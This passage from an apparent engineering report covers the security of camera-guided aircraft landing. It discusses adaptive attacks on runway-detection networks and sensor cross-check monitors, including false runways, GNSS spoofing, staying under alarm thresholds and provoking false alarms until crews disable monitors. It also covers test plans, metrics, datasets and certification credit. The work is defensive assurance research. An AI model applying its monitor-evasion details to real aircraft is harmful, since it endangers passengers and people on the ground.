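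A milder response is also possible, like the slow command on the taxiway. An aircraft cleared for a Category III landing could continue after a small disagreement but raise its decision height from 15 m to 60 m. The crew would then have to see the runway by about 16 seconds before touchdown instead of 4.

Going around is sometimes more dangerous than landing, for example when the aircraft has lost an engine, is short of fuel, or has a thunderstorm across its climb path. Once the crew has selected reverse thrust after touchdown, they can normally no longer go around. In these cases, the decision depends on how large the error could be. If trustworthy sources limit it to 10 m and the main wheels are 6 m from the aircraft's centre, at least 9 m of pavement is left beside them on the example's runway, and landing may well be safer than climbing away. If the error could be 20 m, a wheel could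 leave the pavement.

### Fallbacks that need the attacked signal

A go-around doesn't help much if its route depends on the signal under attack. Many published go-around routes use satellite waypoints, and a flight management system would follow them using the same false position that caused the alarm. The first part of the climb needs less accuracy than a landing, so the inertial unit and the barometric altimeter can guide it. With a velocity error of 0.5 m/s, the aircraft drifts 30 m in the first minute, which is small compared with the width of the airspace normally kept clear of obstacles. In mountains, where the route may require an early turn at an exact point, the designer has to check for each airport whether this guidance is accurate enough.

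ASTM requires the fallback's output to be available when the fallback is selected. For a landing system, this means testing the ILS receiver, the inertial solution and the go-around route before the approach starts, because at 60 m it is too late to discover that the fallback also needs satellites.

Alarms can also chatter, switching control back and forth. If the gap between two position estimates sits exactly at the alarm threshold, random noise pushes about half the readings over it. At 30 independent readings a second, the system would switch about 15 times a second. Designers can set a lower threshold for readmitting the camera and require the gap to stay below it for several seconds. On a 29-second final approach, it is simpler to keep the camera excluded until after landing. This also prevents an attacker from pausing the attack until the camera is readmitted and then resuming.

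### Setting off alarms on purpose

False alarms can stop a landing, which may be all an attacker wants. On March 1, 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about aircraft that weren't there. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the warnings affected at least a dozen flights in four hours and that some crews went around. A radio source apparently caused this disruption unintentionally. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA and Senator Ted Cruz attributed the warnings to counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied involvement.

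Repeated alarms also make crews trust a system less. Across the simulated attacks on collision warnings, terrain warnings and the ILS, Smith and colleagues found that crews switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases. This is a sensible reaction to repeated false alarms, but an attacker can exploit it by triggering false alarms first and introducing the false position once the monitor is off. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought that simulator training for such attacks could be valuable.

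Fuel limits how often an aircraft can go around. A second approach typically takes 10 to 15 minutes, and jets plan to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel in reserve. If the cause is a painted false runway or a transmitter near the airport, the alarm will sound again on the second attempt. The crew should therefore approach another runway or use guidance that relies on neither disputed source. They should also decide whether to divert before the first go-around uses up the fuel a diversion would need.

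Excluding the camera only when two independent references disagree with it makes false alarms harder to cause, because an attacker has to deceive both references. It does this without raising the threshold for disagreement. However, if only one reference correctly detects a false camera position, the system can alert the crew but can't exclude the camera.

### What a pilot can check, and what happens without one

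In clear weather, a pilot looking out of the window can recognise the wrong runway, a taxiway or a glide path that is far too steep. The 10 m displacement is also visible in principle, because the two runway edges appear to lean by different amounts. But a pilot who expects a centred runway could overlook this, and would be more likely to notice it closer to the runway.

Looking out the window helps the pilot most when an attacker has tampered with the image data, because the real scene is unchanged. If the attacker paints the ground instead, the pilot sees the paint too, although a pattern that exploits a quirk of the network may look like nonsense to a person. A cockpit screen showing the camera's picture is not an independent check, because it would also show the altered image data.

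Low visibility removes most of this protection before the decision is due. At a height of 60 m on the example's path, the aircraft is about 1,150 m from the threshold. In 550 m visibility, the usual minimum for Category I, the pilot can see only the outer part of the approach lights. Those lights show roughly whether the aircraft is lined up, but the pilot can't see the runway corners to check the camera's detection of them. In a Category III landing, the runway may appear only at a height of 15 m, which leaves about 1 second after a 3-second reaction.

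An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to look outside or to take over from the automation, a fallback that many designs assume. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot for light aircraft in which the pilot can disconnect the automation if the automatic recovery function fails, and they note that test programs for autonomous aircraft routinely rely on a safety pilot. A remote pilot can partly fill this role, but may be watching video from the attacked camera, and the aircraft travels another 70 m during each second of delay in the link.

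Unlike an airliner, a small uncrewed aircraft can be brought down deliberately. In a German cargo-drone project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. An uncrewed aircraft too large or valuable for this needs another runway within reach where it can land without the disputed sources. Its software should confirm that such a runway is available before starting the approach.

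## Testing the checks against an attacker who knows them

Engineers commonly test a monitor by injecting random faults, such as displaced corners or frozen readings, and counting how many it detects. This works for equipment failures but overstates the protection against an attacker. In the running example, the coherent false runway moves the near corners 37 pixels and the far corners 15, a combined movement of 56 pixels across the eight corner coordinates. If a tester applied errors of the same combined size in random directions, with the orientation known exactly, only about 1 in 50,000 would pass the residual test, because almost every random combination leaves a large residual. A tester who tried 1,000 of them would probably see the monitor detect them all, even though it almost never detects the false runway.

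### Lessons from defenses that failed

Researchers who protect image classifiers ran into this problem years ago. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no published defenses were tested against such attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. They got past all 13 recent defenses they examined, using existing techniques. One of the 13 relied on consistency over time, as the video checks for aircraft do.

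Most of the 13 defenses had already faced attacks that the defense designers called adaptive. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this redesign.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on language models, also assumes an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers systems closer to a landing camera. In its tests, adaptive attacks easily bypassed a defense called SAC, but another called PAD held up. The paper attributes this partly to PAD's complex model, which makes it hard to calculate the gradients that guide an attack. This is limited reassurance, because other search methods don't need gradients.

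### A test plan

The plan starts with a written statement of what the attacker knows and can reach. The safest assumption is that the attacker knows every threshold, filter setting and stored coordinate. The attacker's knowledge of the vision network can vary. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses an attacker who knows a defense's inputs and decision rules but not its network weights, and a weaker one who reuses an attack developed against a different system. The weaker attacker is realistic for landing too, because Theau and Ducoffe have published a complete landing pipeline that anyone could develop attacks against.

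The statement should also list which sources are under attack, such as the camera alone, the satellites alone or both, and give a separate result for each combination. It should also set limits on the attacker, for example on how accurately a satellite spoofer can track the aircraft, because an attacker with no limits can falsify everything and no monitor would pass.

The next step is to search for the largest position error that raises no alarm:

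$$E_{\max} = \max_{a \in A} |e(a)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i(a) \le T_i \text{ for every check } i$$

Here A is the set of attacks that the statement allows, e is the resulting position error, sᵢ is the value that check i calculates, and Tᵢ is its alarm threshold. The equations for each check give a starting point for finding attacks, and running the real software can then reveal others that the equations miss, such as ones that exploit a delay between two checks.

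Testing only with gradient search can make a system look much safer than it is. Theau and Ducoffe looked for the camera roll and image contrast that would cause the largest position error on 100 runway images. With roll of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, a standard gradient search stalled at a median error of about 500 m, and in several tests it did worse than random guessing. A global search, which divides the range of settings into boxes and keeps splitting the most promising ones, passed 1,000 m within 2 seconds per image. These searches covered single images without a monitor, so a tester would have to add the alarm thresholds.

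The attacks a search finds also depend on the score it maximises. Theau and Ducoffe counted a 5,000 m error when the network lost the runway completely. A search that maximises this score may find only attacks that hide the runway, which would make a monitored aircraft go around, and miss those that give a false position and lead it off the centreline. Tramèr and colleagues call for scores in which a higher value always means a stronger attack. For landing, that means scoring lost guidance separately from false guidance.

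If the search produces several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the most damaging one for each image. If two attacks each succeed on a different 50 of 100 approaches, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can choose between them for each approach succeeds every time.

### Flying the attack to the ground

The strongest attacks should then go through a closed-loop simulation, in which the autopilot acts on the false position and the camera view changes as the aircraft moves. Each run should continue to touchdown or through a complete go-around. Recorded video can't show whether the aircraft would have climbed away in time, because the picture doesn't respond to the controls.

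*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* demonstrates such a test. Researchers at the University of Michigan connected their camera-guided autopilot to the X-Plane simulator and wrote limits for speed, descent rate and position as logical formulas. A search tool called Breach then added errors to one quantity at a time, looking for a flight that broke a limit. It found no such flight with sideways errors of up to 6.5 m. With larger errors, the aircraft could exceed the limit on sideways speed.

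The researchers also started approaches from a grid of 441 displaced positions. With perfect position data, the aircraft recovered from sideways offsets of up to 6 m on one side and 7 m on the other. With the camera in the loop, this range shrank to between 4 and 6 m. Some approaches failed when the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the camera's view, which a test on separate images would not have revealed.

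This is a useful model for an attack test, but it needs changes. Breach tried only five samples at each error size, there was no wind, and the checks covered only the last 800 m before the threshold and stopped at a height of 5 m. The limit on sideways position is also very loose, allowing the aircraft to be about 106 m from the centreline at the threshold. Breach changed one quantity at a time, so it could not produce the combinations of errors that a coherent attack needs. *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Jia, 2023) describes another closed-loop simulation, built to find the conditions in which a landing network operates safely.

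Testers should repeat the search in different weather and at different runways, because the best attack in clear air may fail in haze, and runway length changes the geometry. They should also repeat it after every change to the monitor. Old attacks are worth keeping as a quick check for new mistakes, but a monitor that now stops them may have been tuned to stop those particular attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to a test set, which loses its value once the designer has tuned the system on it.

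### What to measure

The main result is a curve of undetected error against false alarms. Suppose the camera and the satellite receiver each have a sideways error with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the monitor makes one independent comparison a second for 29 seconds. The attacker controls only the camera.

| False offset | Approaches with no alarm, threshold 5.5 m | Approaches with no alarm, threshold 4.4 m |
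|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 95% |
| 2 m | 82% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 0.6% |
| 4 m | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The lower threshold detects nearly all 3 m offsets but raises the false alarm rate from about 1 approach in 350 to 1 in 19. More attacks would go undetected if the satellite error stayed constant during the approach, because the 29 comparisons would no longer be independent.

Evaluators should measure time to alert from the moment the error exceeds the alert limit. They should separately count the runs that never raise an alarm, because an average over the detected attacks would leave those runs out.

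Testers also need the share of approaches that end outside the touchdown zone, whose length and width they should fix beforehand. If they counted only aircraft that leave the runway, an attack that put an aircraft 10 m off centre on the example's 50 m runway would count as harmless, because all the wheels would still be on the pavement.

A go-around is needless if the aircraft could have continued safely. Testers should count needless go-arounds separately for ordinary approaches and for attacks, since an attacker may be trying to prevent landings.

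Dario and colleagues use three related measures for runway detectors:

- Safety gain is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

Measures such as residual hazard work well for comparing monitors on the same images, but in an attack test the tester decides how many approaches to attack. If ordinary approaches cause no errors, attacking half of the approaches instead of a tenth makes the residual hazard five times larger with the same monitor. Results for attacked and ordinary approaches should therefore be reported separately.

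### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 3,000 independent simulated approaches produce no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in n = 3,000 approaches, the upper limit p on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. One failure would have raised it to about 1 in 630. Thys and colleagues allow 2 undetected dangerous errors in 10 million, and showing that the rate is within that limit would take 15 million approaches without a failure. At 29 seconds each, that is about 14 years on one computer running in real time, or 5 days on 1,000 computers. That many runs is manageable, but the result could be no more accurate than the simulator.

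The approaches also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames cover only 100 seconds of flight. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of each runway together when they divided their training data, because images of the same runway are too similar. If 3,000 approaches use only 30 runways, and every approach to a runway has the same outcome, they count as only 30 trials and can show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Zhu and colleagues tried out their simulated data in 72 runs, but at only three airports, and they point out that repeated runs on identical inputs are not independent flights.

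Even a correct confidence limit covers only the attacks in the sample. Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the possible attack settings defeats the monitor. About 22% of the time, 3,000 random trials would miss all of them, but an attacker who finds one can use it on every approach. Testers should therefore search for the worst attack first, then estimate how often it succeeds under random wind, noise and lighting. They should use new conditions for that estimate, because an attack can rank first in a search partly by luck.

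### Available data and simulators

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides 14,433 synthetic training images from 32 runways and a test set of about 2,300 images, only 103 of which come from real landings. The researchers labelled the runway corners in these 103 by hand, but the source videos don't give the aircraft's position, so the images can't be used to measure position errors. They also note that Daedalean, a company that has published certification research with the FAA and EASA, has disclosed neither its networks nor its training data. Outsiders therefore can't repeat its tests.

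LARD 2.0 is larger, with about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 airports from five image sources, all in good weather. Bougacha and colleagues chose 30 random aircraft positions per runway for each source, so the images don't form continuous approaches. Neither version includes inertial, GNSS, ILS or radar altimeter data, so neither can test a comparison between sensors. Both are suitable for testing a runway detector, and the synthetic images could also test a single-image residual check. The LARD 2.0 software can also render images along a user-supplied flight path, so a test team could make video and then simulate the other sensors along the same path.

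| Dataset | Pictures | Other sensor data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARD | Mostly synthetic still images, 103 real | None | None |
| LARD 2.0 | Synthetic still images | None | None |
| AIRLAD | Simulated video in rain, fog and snow | None described | None |
| PASS | Simulated video from two cameras | Inertial, altimeter | Faults only |

*Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) introduces AIRLAD, which has 6,340 frames of approaches to Atlanta for each type of weather, enough for about three and a half minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

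A search found no public dataset that pairs runway video with synchronised inertial, GNSS, ILS and radar altimeter data under attack. PASS comes closest, and Zhu and colleagues promise to release it when their paper is published. PASS can shift the stored runway coordinates without changing the picture, which has the same effect as tampering with the database. However, it has no GNSS or ILS data, and its approaches are currently mostly straight in. Its cameras also have a focal length of only about 960 pixels, against 7,350 in the running example. A false 10 m offset at 2 km would therefore move the near corners of the runway by about 5 pixels instead of 37, so detection rates from PASS would not carry over to a camera with a longer lens.

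Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. An attack that fails in one simulator might therefore succeed in another, or on a real camera. Zhu and colleagues checked whether their simulated scenes resembled real ones of the same type, such as desert or coast, and at least 90% did. But that resemblance is weak evidence that a network makes the same corner errors on both. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024), which tests landing software for air taxis in a photorealistic simulator, cautions that simulation can't capture the full complexity of the real world.

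### Formal verification and flight tests

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the aviation software standard DO-178C recognises that testing alone can't show that software has no errors. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Bougacha and colleagues cite work that applies it to networks that find runway keypoints, and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) cites NNLander-VeriF, a verification framework for vision-based landing.

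A proof might show that small changes in brightness can't move a detected corner by more than 2 pixels. Such a proof would not help against a convincing false runway, because a network that reports the false corners accurately is working as intended. Designers can analyse the comparison between sensors directly, but the result depends on the assumed sensor errors and on which sources the attacker controls.

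Flight tests can check those assumptions about sensor errors, but they provide few trials. *FalconWing* (2025) describes ten real landings by a small indoor aircraft. Even ten successes out of ten would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. For the thirty autonomous landings in Airbus's ATTOL project, the figure would be about 10%. Neither set of flights included an attack.

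A flight test could safely include such an attack if the test software altered the camera's position estimate on its way to the monitor while a safety pilot flew on genuine guidance. Researchers did something similar in the 2004 Gulfstream flights when they shifted the runway database. A few dozen approaches flown this way could show whether the alarm sounds as quickly in real wind, vibration and sensor noise as it does in simulation.

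## Claiming credit for dissimilar sensors in a safety assessment

A designer who has tested a cross-check still has to persuade a certification authority that it makes the aircraft safe enough. The argument usually relies on dissimilar redundancy, which means doing one job with differently built systems so that one cause is unlikely to defeat them all. Assessors give dissimilar redundancy a lot of credit, which they calculate by multiplying the systems' failure probabilities. This is valid only if the systems fail independently, but an attacker can make them fail together.

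### How redundancy earns credit

Section 25.1309 of the American and European rules for large aeroplanes bases the acceptable probability of a failure on its consequences, which the regulators' guidance divides into four main classes.

| Class | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
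| Major | Much smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the equipment. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the failures that could lead to it, to show that they meet these targets. They add the probabilities when any one of several failures is enough, and multiply them when two must happen together. In the budget that Thys and colleagues derived for a reserve camera, vision fails with a probability of 1.6×10⁻⁴ per approach and the monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000, so the probability of an undetected vision failure is 1.6×10⁻⁷ per approach.

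Independence also affects assurance levels. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA said it would initially accept no level A or B items inside the learned part of a system. Under ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can include a level C part if an independent part meets level A. A level C vision network could therefore contribute to such a function alongside a level A monitor if the two are independent.

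ARP4761A, the companion standard for safety assessment, provides a method called common mode analysis for checking that failures are independent. At each point where the fault tree multiplies probabilities, the analyst looks for anything that could cause both failures, such as a shared power supply, requirement, calibration procedure or maintenance error. The dependency table used to find common-mode attacks is a good starting point.

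Some assumptions in the reserve-camera design would need this kind of scrutiny. Thys and colleagues treat hardware failures in the optical sensors as random and independent, and mention fitting three sensors for reliability. That is reasonable for a cracked lens, but if a mechanic aligns all three cameras with the same faulty target, all three will be wrong. They also suggest using an outside position estimate to narrow the search for the runway. If that estimate comes from the satellites, the camera depends on them too.

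Even a small shared cause can undo most of the credit. Let p be the probability that vision fails, m the share of failures that the monitor misses, and β the share of vision failures whose cause also defeats the monitor. The combined probability is

$$P = p\,\big[(1-\beta)\,m + \beta\big]$$

With p = 1.6×10⁻⁴ and m = 10⁻³, a β of 1 in 1,000 doubles the result, and a β of 1 in 100 makes it 11 times the budget.

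### Separately written programs that failed together

Doubts about independence are much older than attacks on cameras. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately and taking a vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

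The researchers ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were individually reliable, failing on average about 7 times in 10,000. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, nearly ten times the roughly 130 expected if they had failed independently.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that different programmers had often made equivalent logical errors. Other errors were unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs, which suggests that some inputs were harder than others. Supporters of multiple versions criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

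A camera and a satellite receiver are more plausibly independent than two programs written from one specification, because they measure different things. The experiment applies more directly to a pair of runway networks trained on similar images. Both may perform poorly on a wet runway in low sun, so adding a second network could reduce errors much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

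Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### What intent does to the arithmetic

Let a be the share of approaches that someone attacks, and q the probability that an attack causes a dangerous error without an alarm. The average risk per approach is then

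$$R = a\,q + (1-a)\,p\,m$$

When an aircraft is under attack, the camera's output is already false, so a rises from 1.6×10⁻⁴ to 1 and the risk depends only on q. To stay within the same budget, the monitor could miss only 1.6×10⁻⁷ of attacks, rather than 1 in 1,000 failures, a requirement 6,250 times stricter.

The monitor must also meet this requirement when an attacker has chosen the error to evade it. For a residual test on a single image, q is close to 1 because a coherent false runway does not increase the residual.

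A comparison with an accurate satellite position does much better. Suppose the satellite error has a standard deviation of 1 m, the alarm threshold is 5.5 m, and a camera error above 10 m is dangerous. Such an error goes undetected only if the satellite position is also wrong by more than 4.5 m in the same direction. If satellite errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about 3 times in a million, or 21 times the budget. Lowering the threshold to 4.9 m would meet the budget. With a camera that is also accurate to 1 m and one comparison a second, this would raise the false alarm rate from about 1 approach in 350 to as many as 1 in 65.

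No threshold would meet the budget if the satellite error had a standard deviation of 3 m. If the attacker also shifted the satellite position by 6 m, the false camera position would pass the 4.9 m test more than 80% of the time. The credit for this comparison therefore depends on which sources the attacker can reach.

Thys and colleagues treat satellite and vision failures as mutually exclusive, so the fault trees for the reserve-camera design omit joint attacks, such as jamming the satellite signals so that the aircraft relies on a false camera position.

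### Why a low average isn't enough

No data can support the argument that attacks are too rare to push the average risk over the budget. Even if the average were correct, other objections would remain.

The rate of attack depends on the defense, because attackers may try more often once they know that an attack works. Engine failures, by contrast, don't become more common when a monitor is weak. An attack rate measured before anyone publishes a working method is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

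Attacks also cluster. Suppose a fleet makes 30 million approaches a year and someone attacks three of them. The average is 1 in 10 million, which is within the budget. But if all three attacks happen on one foggy morning at one airport, the risk to passengers landing there that morning is far higher than the average.

Safety rules already limit averaging in some cases. The European version of 25.1309, which the FAA largely matched in 2024, has a requirement for catastrophes caused by two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. The designer must assume that the hidden failure has already happened and show that the catastrophe is still no more likely than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. An assessor could treat an attack the same way, by assuming it is under way and asking how much protection remains. The average is still useful for deciding how much to spend on different defenses.

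### The separate security process

The guidance for 25.1309 covers outside events such as gusts, icing and runway conditions, but excludes sabotage. A separate process covers deliberate electronic interference. Its main standards are DO-326A for the steps and DO-356A for the methods. RTCA publishes them in the United States, and EUROCAE publishes the European equivalents, ED-202A and ED-203A.

The applicant identifies what an attacker might reach, works out how each attack could affect safety, and adds protection where the risk is too high. Because nobody has reliable attack rates, the methods use broad bands to grade how feasible an attack is. A companion document, DO-355, covers how to maintain the protection once the aircraft is in service.

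European rules have required this kind of assessment for large aeroplanes since July 2020, under CS 25.1319. The FAA has still only proposed a matching rule, in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), where it finds its existing regulations, including 25.1309, inadequate for these threats. Beginning with the Boeing 787, it has instead relied on special conditions, which are rules written for one aircraft design at a time.

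By June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), and it was still issuing special conditions, including some for the Boeing 757-200. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on September 15, does not list a final rule either. The proposal covers only large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for small aeroplanes and helicopters, some of which may adopt camera landing before airliners do.

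The assessment depends heavily on which threats the applicant lists. GAO explained in July 2026 that the applicant writes a risk assessment for each cybersecurity special condition, and FAA engineers review it against the aircraft's architecture. If the applicant leaves out false runways, the reviewers have to notice the omission.

### Deception through open sensors

The security rules apply to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The FAA's definition covers unauthorised access or changes to information and aircraft system interfaces, including malware and the effects of external systems. It excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. A camera or radio receiver is hard to fit into this definition because it has to accept whatever light or signal arrives.

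The table applies the definition to attacks on a landing system. The last column is an interpretation, not a ruling by either authority.

| Attack | Relevant wording | Probably covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the stored runway corners | Modification of information | Yes |
| Altering images on the aircraft's network | Modification of information | Yes |
| Sending false satellite signals | The FAA lists GPS and SBAS digital data as a source of vulnerability | Probably |
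| Sending a false ILS beam | Effect of an external system, but an analogue signal | Unclear |
| Jamming satellite signals | Explicit exclusion | No |
| Painting a false runway | Physical attack with no electronic interaction | Probably not |
| Projecting a false pattern onto the runway | Electronic equipment, but it acts on the scene | Unclear |

The FAA's proposal words the exclusion in two ways. A footnote, quoting RTCA's glossary, excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming", while the main text excludes physical attacks "or electromagnetic jamming". Under the footnote's wording, jamming is a kind of physical attack, so an applicant could argue that a false ILS beam is one too.

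A runway painted to mislead the vision system could fall outside both the safety and security assessments, because the safety guidance excludes sabotage and the security rules exclude physical attacks. Airport security and runway inspections offer some protection, but neither shows how the landing system would respond.

The proposed wording does help with attacks that spread between systems. It requires applicants to consider equipment "separately and in relation to other systems", because the working group behind it was concerned that threats could spread this way. An assessor can use this requirement to ask how a false satellite position would affect the camera's search area.

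### What the AI rules add

The EU's AI Act may close part of the gap. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to deal, where appropriate, with inputs designed to make a model err, and it does not limit these to electronic inputs. EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the section of the Act containing this article. A ground pattern that makes a network misplace the runway's corners would fit Article 15's description, but a convincing false runway fits less well, because a network that accurately locates the false corners has arguably made no error.

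The timetable is uncertain. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's summary for a September conference (EASA, 2026) lists only the first.

For now, EASA's 2024 guidance is more specific about monitors. It calls for designers who duplicate a function to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. It also calls for them to analyse how later processing changes the network's failure probabilities, and a cross-check would receive numerical credit in that analysis. But EASA warns that the usual error estimates are averages over all inputs and acknowledges that they are difficult to connect to safety probabilities. An average over ordinary runway images doesn't give the expected error on an image that an attacker has chosen.

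Under the guidance, a designer may use extra safety measures to make up for limited understanding of how a network learned or why it gives an answer, but not for an incomplete security assessment. Even a good cross-check therefore doesn't remove the need for that assessment.

In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the guidance, extending it to operations where the person responsible may be remote or absent. The safety budget would then need recalculating, because without the factor of 7 that Thys and colleagues credit to the crew, the allowance for undetected dangerous errors falls from 3.5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁸ per approach.

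SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation on the draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, limits the first issue to assurance level C and excludes information security. The draft also treats supporting hardware, including sensors, as failing at random, which fits a camera that breaks but not one that an attacker is deceiving. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but by late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31. A separate report on information security for aviation AI was also a draft with the same target date.

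### How much credit to give

One position is that dissimilar sensors should keep their full numerical credit, provided the applicant shows security separately. No authority has stated this specifically for camera landing, but the FAA and EASA currently divide the work this way. The best argument for keeping the safety and security assessments separate is that engineers can estimate how often receivers fail, and adding a guessed attack rate would make the total meaningless without making the aircraft safer. This position is convincing for attacks that the security process clearly covers, such as tampering with a database, but much weaker for a painted runway, which may fall outside both assessments.

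Others would give only qualitative credit, accepting a second sensor as a useful layer of defense without multiplying probabilities. Butler and Finelli's argument supports this for separately written software, though they weren't writing about sensors. Aviation already handles software similarly, by requiring a level of rigour in its development instead of a failure rate. Ghazanfari and colleagues list sensor voting and consistency checks as defenses for air taxis without assigning them probabilities in their summary. This approach avoids false precision, but a designer can't use it to choose between alarm thresholds of 5 m and 50 m. It also discards the well-supported part of the calculation, since satellite receivers and cameras fail independently in many ordinary cases.

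The strictest position is to give no credit for dissimilar sensors until the applicant shows that they stay independent under attack. No aviation authority appears to have adopted this position. The closest support comes from security research, where Tramèr and colleagues expect a defense to be tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat it before anyone relies on it. The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe also supports this position, because one false satellite signal that misleads both the receiver and the camera's search area works much like a single failure. But nobody can prove independence against every possible attacker. Aircraft already land on ILS signals that have no authentication, so requiring such proof would hold cameras to a standard that existing systems don't meet. It might also discourage designers from fitting a cross-check that would stop most attacks.

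The best approach is to separate the two claims. For random faults, dissimilar sensors can keep their numerical credit if common mode analysis supports it. For attacks, the applicant should assume the attack is happening and calculate q for each set of sources that an attacker could plausibly control. The applicant can claim credit for the cross-check against that attack if q is low, as it can be with an accurate and genuine satellite position. If q is close to 1, the applicant can claim no credit and needs another defense or a limit on when the system may operate. This avoids guessing an attack rate, although someone still has to decide which attacks are plausible.

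### What an assessor should ask to see

- **Evidence at every multiplication.** For each pair of failures that the fault tree multiplies, the applicant should list the inputs they share and explain why no single cause can produce both. The applicant should also state how large β could become before the claim fails.
- **The source of the vision failure rate.** Thys and colleagues suggest that plausibility checks can reduce the failure rate before the monitor acts. If a satellite comparison helped to bring the rate down to 1.6×10⁻⁴, the applicant can't count the same comparison again as the monitor that catches 999 failures in 1,000.
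- **Results with the attack assumed.** For each combination of attacked sources, the assessor needs the largest position error that raises no alarm and the probability of missing a dangerous one.
- **One threshold for all the claims.** An applicant might meet the attack requirement at 4.9 m but quote the false alarm rate at 5.5 m. Both results should come from the settings that will fly.
- **An owner for every deception.** A single table should show whether the safety assessment, the security assessment or the airport deals with each attack, including painted runways and false ILS beams.
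- **The conditions that end the credit.** If the claim depends on genuine satellite signals, the applicant should show how the aircraft recognises that they are no longer available or trustworthy, and what it does next.
- **Records from service.** EASA's guidance calls for data that shows whether design assumptions still hold. For a landing camera, this should include the gap between the camera and each reference on every approach. The applicant should also name who will repeat the attack analysis when researchers publish a new method.
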